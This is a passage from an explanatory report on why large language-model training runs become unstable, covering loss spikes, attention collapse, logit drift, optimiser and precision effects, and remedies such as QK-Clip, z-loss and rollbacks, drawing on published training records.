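More compute can therefore make up for some missing text, but it takes a lot of compute. If these ratios hold for large corpora, a developer who ran out of new text could repeat existing text for about two years and then turn to strong weight decay and ensembles. But Kim and colleagues' largest corpus was about a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3's, and nobody has shown that the ratios hold at Llama 3's scale.

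The savings from these methods also can't simply be multiplied together, because most of the methods work by preventing memorisation, and each adds less once another is in place. Diffusion, for example, added less after strong weight decay had been applied. Stern and colleagues describe regularisation, ensembling and their own method of training on other data first as competing answers to the same question.

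Developers can already use these methods where text is scarce but compute is not, such as for small languages or specialised subjects. A model trained mainly on ordinary web text benefits less, especially if it is small and over-trained.

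## Why do large training runs become unstable?

The scaling laws describe runs that finished, but some large runs finish only because engineers step in. A well-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022. Its training loss spiked about 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, Google's engineers returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state) from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

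The engineers also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and the spikes did not recur. The text alone therefore can't have caused them, and a spike occurred only when the model was in a particular state as it trained on a particular batch. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters. When Ling's loss spiked, the training program skipped that update and put the text back into later batches at random, and the model still improved.

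*K2-Horizon* reports that the loss of its 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The K2 Team resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. The run got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000, presumably because it then arrived with slightly different parameters. New spikes soon followed, and the team resumed from one later checkpoint more than forty times. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, in small models, skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike.

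*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss sometimes diverged while Meta was training OPT-175B, an open model of GPT-3's size. The loss rose and did not come back down, and the team recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. The divergences coincided with a surge in the final layer's activations, the numbers it outputs. The original learning rate may have contributed. Developers usually use lower rates for larger models, but OPT-175B's rate peaked at 0.00012, compared with 0.00008 for Meta's 66-billion-parameter version.

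*BLOOM* (2022) reports that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had only one loss spike and quickly recovered. Models of almost the same size can therefore differ greatly in stability.

### Hardware faults are a separate problem

Many interruptions to training are unrelated to the loss. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of OPT-175B and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The total number of restarts is therefore a poor measure of how often the training itself became unstable.

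Meta's record of training Llama 3 405B separates the two problems most clearly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these stops, 47 were planned, and a table in the paper groups the 419 unplanned ones by cause.

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
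| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 |
| Other | 30 |

Training stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, but the loss rarely spiked and Meta never had to intervene because of divergence. Automated restarts handled almost all of the stops, and the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

A hardware fault delays a run, but training can resume from the last checkpoint with no lasting effect. An optimisation failure can return after a restart because its cause may already be in the checkpoint. The two problems overlap when a chip silently returns a wrong number, which can corrupt the parameters without stopping the job. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to such errors.

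### Attention collapse

For each token, the attention mechanism computes one list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It scores each pair of tokens with an attention logit:

attention logit = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of each list. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives attention weights that add up to 1.

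Suppose a token attends to four tokens with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Doubling every number in the queries and keys multiplies each logit by four. The last column of the table shows how quickly the first attention weight, p, changes with its logit. This rate is p × (1 − p).

| Size of queries and keys | Logits | Attention weights | Sensitivity of first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.229 |
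| Doubled | 8, 4, 0, −4 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Tripled | 18, 9, 0, −9 | 0.9999, 0.0001, 0.0000, 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, attention has collapsed onto a single token. The gradient for the logits is then almost zero, so training can hardly correct a bad choice of token. When two large logits are close together, attention is instead too sensitive to small relative changes. If one logit is 4,000, a 0.1 per cent increase raises it by 4 and multiplies that token's weight relative to the other's by about 55.

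Researchers at Google found that training a 22-billion-parameter vision model became unstable as its attention logits grew. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that the logits grow because the queries and keys get larger, not because they point in more similar directions. They also forced large attention logits on a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss worsened when the largest logit reached about 1,000, and at 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

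### Drifting output logits

The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, and another softmax turns these output logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction loss does not keep the average logit near zero.

With plain gradient descent, the average logit would change little. The gradient for each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct token, so the gradients sum to zero. But the Adam optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. If their typical sizes are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, dividing gives 1, 3 and −1, which sum to 3. The update then lowers the average logit, which can drift far over many steps.

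Chen and colleagues argue that this drift, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic, causes damage through rounding. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that between 256 and 512 can represent only even numbers. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.5 and 1.5, which makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second. If both drift up by 256, they become 258.5 and 257.5, which both round to 258, so the model assigns the two tokens the same probability.

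To test this, the researchers trained 28-million-parameter models on about 28 times the compute-optimal number of tokens and varied the precision of the last layer. With Adam, the output logits grew at every precision, but only the low-precision runs failed, and the lowest-precision run failed first. Rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Runs with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable throughout. This is strong evidence that rounding error turns logit growth into training failure, at least in small models.

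Training can become unstable very late in a run. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 per parameter. Their losses were nearly identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered. The output logits drifted further in longer runs, so over-training increases this risk. Weight decay delays this kind of failure, and the researchers trained without it, so their results don't show how often ordinary runs would fail this way.

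### Out-of-date averages in Adam

Adam divides a running average of a parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, known as the second moment. This keeps steps at a sensible size as long as the second moment reflects current gradients. If the gradients suddenly grow, the steps are too large until the second moment catches up.

A setting called β₂ controls how quickly it catches up. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01 and then rises to 1 and stays there. If β₂ is 0.999, so that the second moment reflects roughly the last thousand steps, Adam's updates peak at 6.6 times their normal size after about 12 steps. If β₂ is 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 steps, they peak at only 1.1 times. (Both figures assume the usual setting for the average of the gradients, β₁ = 0.9.)

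*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traces loss spikes to the optimizer's second-moment estimate lagging behind the gradients in the layer that first processes the image. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes the same lag and supports the explanation with experiments that lower β₂, which makes the estimate update faster, including in a 187-million-parameter language model. Changing the batch size during a run can also cause spikes. In *COPUS*, the learning rate rises with the batch size while the second-moment estimate still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large until the estimate catches up.

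An out-of-date second moment can't be the whole explanation, because both OPT-175B and the K2-Horizon models had a β₂ of 0.95. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) attributes instability to gradients in the earlier layers becoming correlated over time. If successive gradients have random signs, they largely cancel in Adam's average, and a typical update is about a quarter as large as when they all have the same sign. When the gradients for many parameters stop cancelling at the same time, the model's weights can change much more in a single step.

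The sharpness of the loss surface, which may also make over-trained models fragile, matters too. Near a minimum, a plain gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by:

1 − learning rate × sharpness

In gradient descent, if the learning rate is above 2 / sharpness, where sharpness is the maximum curvature of the loss, each step lands further from the minimum than the last. Wortsman and colleagues describe earlier work showing that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2 / learning rate. The loss then spikes, and the parameters move to a flatter region where training can continue. Adam has a similar limit, but with a low β₂ it can shrink its steps before the loss spikes. High curvature and Adam's out-of-date average of squared gradients probably act together to cause instability, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

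### Rounding errors at low precision

Many recent chips can compute with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. Microscaling formats reduce the loss of precision by grouping numbers into blocks, typically of 32, and giving each block a shared scale.

In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), Su, Kwun and colleagues trained nearly a thousand language models with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All the runs in bfloat16 converged. Some runs in 8-bit and 6-bit microscaling formats diverged and never recovered, mainly those with larger models and more training.

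The researchers traced much of the problem to layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size and then multiplies them by learned weights. These weights often become almost equal during training. Suppose a block contains only weights between 0.93 and 0.97. The block's shared scale has to be a power of two, and in one common 8-bit format the largest number the block can then represent is 0.875, so every weight is rounded down to that value. These errors all go in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel as random rounding errors would, and they bias the gradient at every step.

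Su and colleagues isolated the effect of precision by training small networks twice, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. At learning rates of 0.0001 or less, every format was stable. At 0.0005, two of the 32-bit runs and six of the 8-bit runs became unstable, and at 0.001 some runs failed in every format. Low precision therefore narrows the range of safe learning rates, but it can still work for large runs, since DeepSeek trained V3 with a different 8-bit method.

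### Router imbalance

A mixture of experts can also fail because of its router. Only the experts that the router scores highest for a token learn from it. If one expert is slightly better at the start, it receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives still more. A few experts may eventually process almost all the tokens while the others remain nearly untrained. The model then has far less useful capacity than its total parameter count suggests.

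Routing can also make a model's output change abruptly. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the parameters can send a token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different.

### The same failures in small models

Several teams had reported that large models became unstable with settings that worked well for smaller ones. Wortsman and colleagues tested whether small models would fail in the same way at higher learning rates, which would let researchers study the problem with much less compute. They trained models similar to GPT-2 for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

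Attention collapse and drifting output logits appeared in small models too. At a learning rate of 0.1, output logits drifted towards the end of training even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. Remedies developers had used on large models also worked on the small ones, which suggests that the underlying failures are the same.

Without a remedy for attention collapse, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Even with the remedy, learning-rate sensitivity, which is the average final loss over the seven rates minus the final loss at the best rate, increased with model size. Adding layers raised it faster than making layers wider.

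They then tried to predict a failure. For each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 against model size and fitted a curve. Every run with a value above 10,000 had diverged. For a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted from the curve that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that value. They trained that model without the remedy, and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value. This is only one prediction, but it shows that small experiments can reveal some failures before a large run starts.

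"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" describes a previously undocumented problem caused by gradients shrinking as models and learning rates grow. The Adam optimizer adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. At the largest model size and learning rate tested, the gradients were about as small as this constant, so Adam's updates became too small and parts of the model learned less than they should have. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

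These experiments looked only at slow divergence. They don't show that small models can predict the brief, sudden spikes that interrupted PaLM.

### Noisy text

Web text contains random strings, such as codes that identify files. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether such noise can make training diverge. They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setup with 20 random seeds. No run on clean text diverged.

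Noise caused some runs to diverge, but not all. In one example with 15 per cent noise, two of four 1.3-billion-parameter runs diverged, although the four differed only in their random seed. Noise made from a small set of tokens did the most harm, and it hardly mattered whether those tokens were common or rare in the clean text.

At the same noise level, larger models diverged more often. Depth again mattered more than width, which had little effect. With only 5 per cent noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 per cent of runs. Mixtures of experts diverged about as often as dense models with the same number of active parameters. Some experts received more noise than others, but did not have larger activations.

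Attention logits can help identify why a run diverged. At step 1,000, maximum logits were above about 4,000 in runs that later diverged because of a high learning rate, and between about 1,800 and 4,000 in runs that diverged because of noise. These thresholds held across several model sizes, but they depend on when the logits are measured. Wortsman and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 applied to a later step.

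Even after adjusting for width, the learning rate in these experiments was about ten times what Meta used for its OPT model of similar size, so ordinary runs may tolerate more noise. But there is some evidence from real text too. Meta's team removed parts of OPT's corpus partly because they caused spikes in the gradient of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Loosening filters to get more text may therefore also make training less stable.

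### Spikes in the K2 models

The K2 Team published unusually complete training logs for its six K2-Horizon models. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation, and a rollback whenever a run went back by more than 250 steps. The table converts these counts into rates. The counts include spikes on parts of a run that the team later discarded, so a spike that recurred after a restart is counted again.

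| Model | Peak learning rate | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Spikes in first 40% of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008 | 11 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 21 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 46 | 3.9 | 43% |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 10 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 127 | 13.8 | 49% |
| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 45 | 4.6 | 62% |

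Most spikes were harmless. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of the spikes that remained in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer. But in one discarded part of the run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The longest rollback for this model discarded 4,217 steps of training, or about 141 billion tokens.

*K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the K2 Team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model came in the first 40 per cent of training, and that they were especially frequent in the first 20 per cent. The 0.9B model in K2-Horizon shows the same pattern. Both models' learning rates fell gradually for most of the run, whereas the other five K2-Horizon models had a constant learning rate and continued to spike. The team suspects that the constant rate is the reason. In Su and colleagues' small networks, a falling rate mainly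 suppressed the later failures, which supports this explanation.

The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, gave almost no warning of spikes. In the 375B run, an unusually high norm in the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but a high norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. Even the high norm in those last ten steps may have been the start of the spike. Slow failures are easier to predict. In Su and colleagues' language models, the gradient norm typically grew for some time before the loss jumped, and in Chen and colleagues' runs, the output logits grew long before the loss diverged.

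### Does size itself cause instability?

The K2-Horizon spike counts don't rise steadily with model size. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, but the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 32B model had half the learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. The 3.7B and 36B models shared both their batches and their learning rate, and the smaller one had 226 spikes compared with 33 for the larger. However, the 36B model is a mixture of experts with only 4.7 billion active parameters, so this pair is better evidence about the effect of total parameters than about the effect of active ones.

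The largest model had the highest rate of rollbacks, but its data and batch size also differed from those of the other models, and it lacked a change to the normalisation layers that the four middle-sized models shared. If we count only spikes in the final training history, it had 40 and 30 per 100,000 steps in the two phases, close to the 7B model's 37. Llama 3 405B, a larger dense model than any in the K2 family, needed no intervention for divergence.

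Tiny models fail in the same ways as large ones when the learning rate is high enough, so size is not the root cause of instability. But larger models are usually easier to destabilize. In the controlled experiments, they diverged at lower learning rates and with less noise, especially when they had more layers. Enlarging a model without changing its training settings may well make it fail. Developers normally adjust for this. The K2 Team, for example, lowered the learning rate roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of active parameters. None of these runs suggests that models above a certain size fail at every learning rate.

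## Which techniques keep large runs stable, and do they remove the limit?

Large runs fail for different reasons, so developers combine several techniques. The table matches the main ones to the failures they target.

| Failure | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Oversized steps early in training | Warmup |
| Sudden large gradients | Gradient clipping |
| Attention collapse | Query–key normalisation, QK-Clip |
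| Drifting output logits | z-loss, centring, a more precise output layer |
| Signals that grow from layer to layer | Normalisation placement, constrained residual connections |
| Router imbalance | Balancing biases and penalties |
| A spike that has already happened | Rollback, sometimes with skipped batches |

### Limiting the size of each step

A new model's parameters are random and Adam's running averages rest on only a few batches, so large early steps are risky. Warmup raises the learning rate gradually over the first W steps:

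learning rate at step t = peak learning rate × t / W

DeepSeek reports using 2,000 warmup steps for its V4 models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The K2 Team used 3,000 for most of its models and 4,500 for the largest. Partway through the largest model's run, the team changed the data and discarded Adam's averages, so it warmed up again over 1,000 steps. Wortsman and colleagues found that a longer warmup made models, especially larger ones, less sensitive to the learning rate.

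Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold c:

gradient used = gradient × min(1, c / gradient norm)

If the clipping threshold c is 1, a gradient with a norm of 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size. *K2-Horizon* reports that clipping at this threshold affected about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase of the largest model's run and 0.5 per cent in the second, yet the run still spiked. One weakness is that the threshold is fixed. If the norm is usually 0.1, it can grow tenfold before clipping takes effect, and Adam's steps may already be too large because its average of squared gradients is out of date.

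### Query–key normalisation

To prevent attention collapse, many models rescale every query and key before multiplying them:

normalised x = x / √(average of x²)

A list of d numbers then always has length √d, so the largest possible attention logit is √d × √d / √d = √d, however large the weights become. For d = 128 the limit is about 11, far below the 1,000 at which Wortsman and colleagues' small model began to get worse.

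Some attention designs don't allow this. Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot, stores keys in a compressed form to save memory. The finished model never computes the full keys when it runs, so they can't be normalised. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (*Kimi K2*, 2025) also rejected soft-capping, which squeezes large logits below a limit, because the queries and keys behind them can keep growing.

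### Muon and QK-Clip

Moonshot needed another solution because it trained Kimi K2 with Muon. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. For a matrix W with n rows and m columns, each training step does the following:

1. Add the new gradient G to a decaying sum of earlier gradients: M ← μM + G.
2. Orthogonalise M and rescale the result: O ← 0.2 × √max(n, m) × orthogonalised M.
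3. Update the weights: W ← W − η(O + λW).

Here μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

Muon differs in its second step, orthogonalisation. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Orthogonalising sets them all to about 1. If the summed gradients would change a layer by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes it about equally in both, so directions with weak gradients are not neglected.

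Computing the singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest version, each pass replaces a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four passes, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 1.00. Muon then rescales the matrix so that its entries have a typical size of 0.2, close to that of Adam's updates.

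Bai and colleagues report that Muon does substantially better than AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, with the same compute and data. But attention logits exploded more often with Muon. In a test run on a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest logit soon exceeded 1,000.

Their remedy, QK-Clip, acts on individual attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer:

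1. While the model processes a batch, record the largest attention logit S in each head.
2. Let Muon update the weights as usual.
3. If S is above 100 in some head, calculate γ = 100 / S.
4. Multiply that head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

If S is 400, γ is 0.25, and the algorithm halves the query and key weights, which would reduce the logit to 100. In Kimi K2, the heads share one part of each key, and shrinking that part would affect every head, so QK-Clip doesn't change it and multiplies the matching part of the head's query by the full γ instead. Only a few heads have exploding logits, so leaving the other heads' weights unchanged limits the interference.

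Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with this method on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The published loss curve omits only the very first steps and has no smoothing that could hide a spike. The largest logits quickly reached 100 and stayed there until about 30 per cent of the way through training, when they fell to a stable range, so QK-Clip acted mainly early in training. Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip, so nobody knows how many spikes it prevented, but the logits in the smaller test run suggest that plain Muon would have been risky.

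### When normalisation fails to hold

Models that can use query–key normalisation may still need care when trained with Muon. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model based on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. OLMo-3-7B normalises the queries of all 32 heads in a layer together, and does the same with the keys. This limits their combined size, but one head can account for most of it. With 128 numbers per head, the largest possible logit before any learned rescaling is about 360 (32 × 11.3), compared with about 11 if each head were normalised separately.

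In tests with Muon, a few attention heads grew much larger than the rest, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately, with all other settings the same, kept the logits bounded. The developers attribute the problem to Muon updating all the heads' weights as one matrix while the shared normalisation controls only their total size. They kept the shared normalisation in the main run for a fair comparison with OLMo-3-7B, and that run still completed 5.73 trillion tokens with a lower loss than OLMo-3-7B's.

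Many models multiply each normalised number by a learned gain, which can also weaken the protection. If the gains for queries and keys both grow tenfold, the logits can grow a hundredfold.

Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, saw this happen in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Query–key normalisation helped at first, but the gains and a separate learned scale kept growing while the training loss stayed almost constant. The gradient norm rose only later. Their runs were stable after they removed the gains and gave each head a single learned scale, kept small by weight decay. Their models have only 27 million to 214 million parameters and don't process ordinary text, so this is weaker evidence about language models, though the arithmetic of the gains is the same.

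Gains can also improve stability. Chen and colleagues compared five pairs of language models that differed only in whether their normalisation layers had learned gains, and the models with gains had far fewer spikes. These models also used query–key normalisation, so the result concerns gains across the network and doesn't rule out the problem with gains in attention.

### Controlling output logits

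Google introduced the z-loss with PaLM to stop output logits from drifting. It adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (ln Z)²

The z-loss adds a penalty of λ(log Z)² to the training loss, where Z is the sum of *e* raised to each output logit and λ is usually 0.0001. If a model had only two possible tokens, with logits of 2.5 and 1.5, the penalty would be 0.0008. If both logits drifted up by 256, it would rise to 6.7. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the logits back down.

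Chen and colleagues compared the z-loss with two alternatives. Centring subtracts the average of all the tokens' output vectors from each of them after every step, which keeps the average logit at zero. The other trains the output layer using ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and the rest of the model using AdamW. Because ordinary gradient descent doesn't rescale each parameter's update separately, as Adam does, updates to the output layer no longer change the average logit.

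All three methods made 404-million-parameter models more stable and kept rounding errors small. At the highest learning rate, however, only the version with ordinary gradient descent on the output layer remained stable. Every version with AdamW on that layer failed, even with careful tuning and the z-loss or centring. A 32-bit output layer is another remedy. Su and colleagues studied the rounding problems in 8-bit training and found that some mixtures of high and low precision performed about as well as full precision.

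### Controlling signals between layers

A transformer adds the output of each block to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Developers can normalise the stream after the addition or normalise only the block's input:

after the addition: new x = normalise(x + block(x))

before the block: new x = x + block(normalise(x))

The original transformer normalised the residual stream after adding each block's output. Most large language models instead normalise each block's input, which gives gradients a direct path from the last layer to the first. But normalising the input doesn't limit how much a block adds to the stream. Qu and colleagues tried also normalising the output of attention before adding it. This stabilised training but lowered accuracy in short tests, so they left it out.

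The K2 Team changed the normalisation in its 7B model. When 4,096 numbers are normalised together, a single number can be as large as √4,096, or 64. The model instead normalises four groups of 1,024 numbers separately, which lowers the limit to 32. *K2-Horizon* says this made training much more stable, but the model still needed 43 rollbacks, so the change is at best a partial solution.

DeepSeek's V4 models have four parallel residual streams, which each layer mixes using a learned matrix. Unrestricted mixing often made training unstable in deep models. If every layer enlarged the signal by 10 per cent, 61 layers would enlarge it more than 300 times. DeepSeek therefore requires each matrix to have non-negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing averages the streams and can't amplify them. The program makes every entry positive, then rescales the columns and rows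 in turn, 20 times.

Mixture-of-experts models also need to spread tokens across their experts. DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, raising it for experts that receive too few tokens and lowering it for those that receive too many. It also uses a small penalty to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text.

### Going back to a checkpoint

When prevention fails and the loss spikes, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and sometimes skip the batches that preceded the spike. The K2 Team automated the return to a checkpoint for its largest model. Every half hour, a program checked the recent losses. If ten steps in a row had losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, the program restarted the run from a checkpoint before the problem. Engineers decided when to go back further.

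Skipping batches can save a run, but Chen and colleagues found that it only postpones loss spikes. They also tried ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest losses. Visible spikes disappeared, but the models learned less well, perhaps because difficult tokens are useful as well as disruptive.

### Choosing settings on small models

A learning rate that is too high for a model's size makes many of these failures more likely. Testing several rates at full size would take several full runs, so developers tune small models and carry the settings over to the large model, a practice called hyperparameter transfer.

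Under the standard setup, the best learning rate depends on a model's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. Consider one output of a layer with width n:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a layer of width n, each output is the sum of n inputs multiplied by their weights. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and weights of about 1/√n keep the output near 1 if the inputs are near 1. Adam then moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so the changes add up. One step therefore changes the output by about n times the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 for a width of 256 and about 4.1 for a width of 4,096.

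Maximal-update parametrisation, a 2022 method by Yang and colleagues, corrects for this by setting these layers' learning rates in proportion to 1/n. In the example, the wide model's rate falls to 0.0000625, and its output again changes by 0.26. The embedding table keeps its original rate because each token uses only one row, so there is no sum over n inputs. The method also scales down the output layer as width grows, and divides attention scores by d instead of √d because trained queries and keys can point in similar directions.

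With these changes, the best learning rate stays roughly the same as models get wider. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed this but found that the method didn't make models less sensitive to a poorly chosen rate. The method also doesn't include a rule for adjusting the rate for longer runs or larger batches.

The K2 Team kept the standard setup and used small experiments to derive its rule that the learning rate scales as 1/√N, where N is the number of active parameters. For models of the same depth, N grows roughly as the square of the width n, so the rule also scales the rate roughly as 1/n, but for the whole model. In a separate test, the team increased the number of experts from 4 to 128 and saw no clear trend in the best learning rate, though the results were noisy and batch size and training length also varied.

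The team scaled weight decay too. It calculated how quickly the decay makes a model forget its earlier parameter values, as a fraction of the run:

forgetting time = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

This comes to about 5 per cent of the run for the 7B model and 10 per cent for the 32B model, which had fewer training tokens per parameter.

*K2-Horizon* then compared the loss curves of the four models that shared a corpus, dividing each model's loss by its final value and plotting it against the share of training completed after warmup. The four curves were almost identical. Dividing by the final loss forces the curves to meet at the end, but it doesn't force the earlier parts to match, so the earlier match is good evidence that the settings suited all four sizes. A developer could use a small model's curve to predict a large model's and notice early if the large run falls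 behind.

An unstable run can still produce a matching curve, because the curve leaves out the steps the team discarded. The 7B model's curve matches the others despite its 43 rollbacks.

### Detecting trouble before the loss rises

Some faults damage a model long before the damage appears in its loss. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, tested two monitors on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. They deliberately added rounding errors to FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly.

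With the most severe errors, the loss began to rise near step 19,000, but the attention weights were already changing abnormally at step 15,000, when the loss and gradient norm were still falling and benchmark scores were still improving. The first monitor takes the change in the weights over the previous 500 steps and measures how evenly it spreads across different directions. A healthy run changes the weights in many directions, whereas these errors kept changing them in the same few. By step 15,000, one measure of this spread had fallen to 51 per cent of its value in a healthy run. The same measure applied to the weights themselves was still at 96 per cent, because thousands of earlier steps hid the recent change.

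Milder errors were easier to detect in the product of the query and key weights, which determines the attention logits. Shortly before the loss rose in one run with milder errors, the spread of changes was 26 per cent below normal for the product and 17 per cent below normal for the separate weights.

The second monitor watches the router. For each token, it calculates the entropy of the router's probabilities:

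entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all experts)

With 128 equally likely experts, the entropy is 4.85. If one expert has a probability of 99 per cent and the others share the rest, the entropy is about 0.1. High learning rates made the entropy fall, and a balancing penalty helped it recover except at the highest rate. The attention fault barely affected this monitor at first, so using both monitors could help engineers find the source of a problem.

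These monitors have not passed a realistic test. The researchers knew which fault they had added and could compare each run with a healthy one, but a developer training a single frontier model has neither advantage. The experiments also don't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms, or whether they could predict the brief spikes that troubled the K2 Team.

### Is there a maximum stable size?

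Better training methods have clearly raised the maximum model size that instability allows, so that maximum isn't fixed. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, a 4.8-billion-parameter model without query–key normalisation diverged at a learning rate where models with normalisation trained stably. Developers have since trained models with more than a trillion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Optimiser | Stability record |
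|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | AdamW | No rollbacks |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 15.5 trillion | Muon with QK-Clip | No loss spikes |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | AdamW | 40 rollbacks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Mostly Muon | Recurring spikes until DeepSeek added new methods |

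The least stable runs in the table belong to the smallest model and the largest, so total size doesn't explain the differences.

DeepSeek's experience shows that training instability isn't solved. The company reported in 2024 that V3 had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks. For V4, it kept much of V3's design but changed the optimiser, attention and residual connections, and made the largest model more than twice as big. Spikes became a serious problem during V4's training, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that rollbacks stopped them only temporarily.

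DeepSeek traced the spikes to unusually large values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. The first of its two remedies, anticipatory routing, chooses each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and uses the current parameters for everything else. A sudden change in the parameters then can't immediately change the routing. This makes training about 20 per cent slower, so the program turns it on only after a spike, together with a short rollback, and later turns it off.

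The second remedy limits the large values directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers. DeepSeek keeps one number in each pair between −10 and 10 and the other below 10. Together, the two remedies kept training stable without making the models worse. DeepSeek says it does not yet fully understand why they work.

So much changed between V3 and V4 that it is impossible to say which change brought the spikes back. DeepSeek had chosen Muon partly because it expected better stability. *EnergyCal* (2026) proposes another way to control loss spikes in models that, like V4, combine Muon-type optimisers with sparse mixtures of experts. Older methods do not guarantee stability either, since the largest K2-Horizon model used AdamW, warmup and clipping and was still unstable. Developers can usually find a remedy, but a new optimiser or architecture may require a different remedy.

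### What does instability cost?

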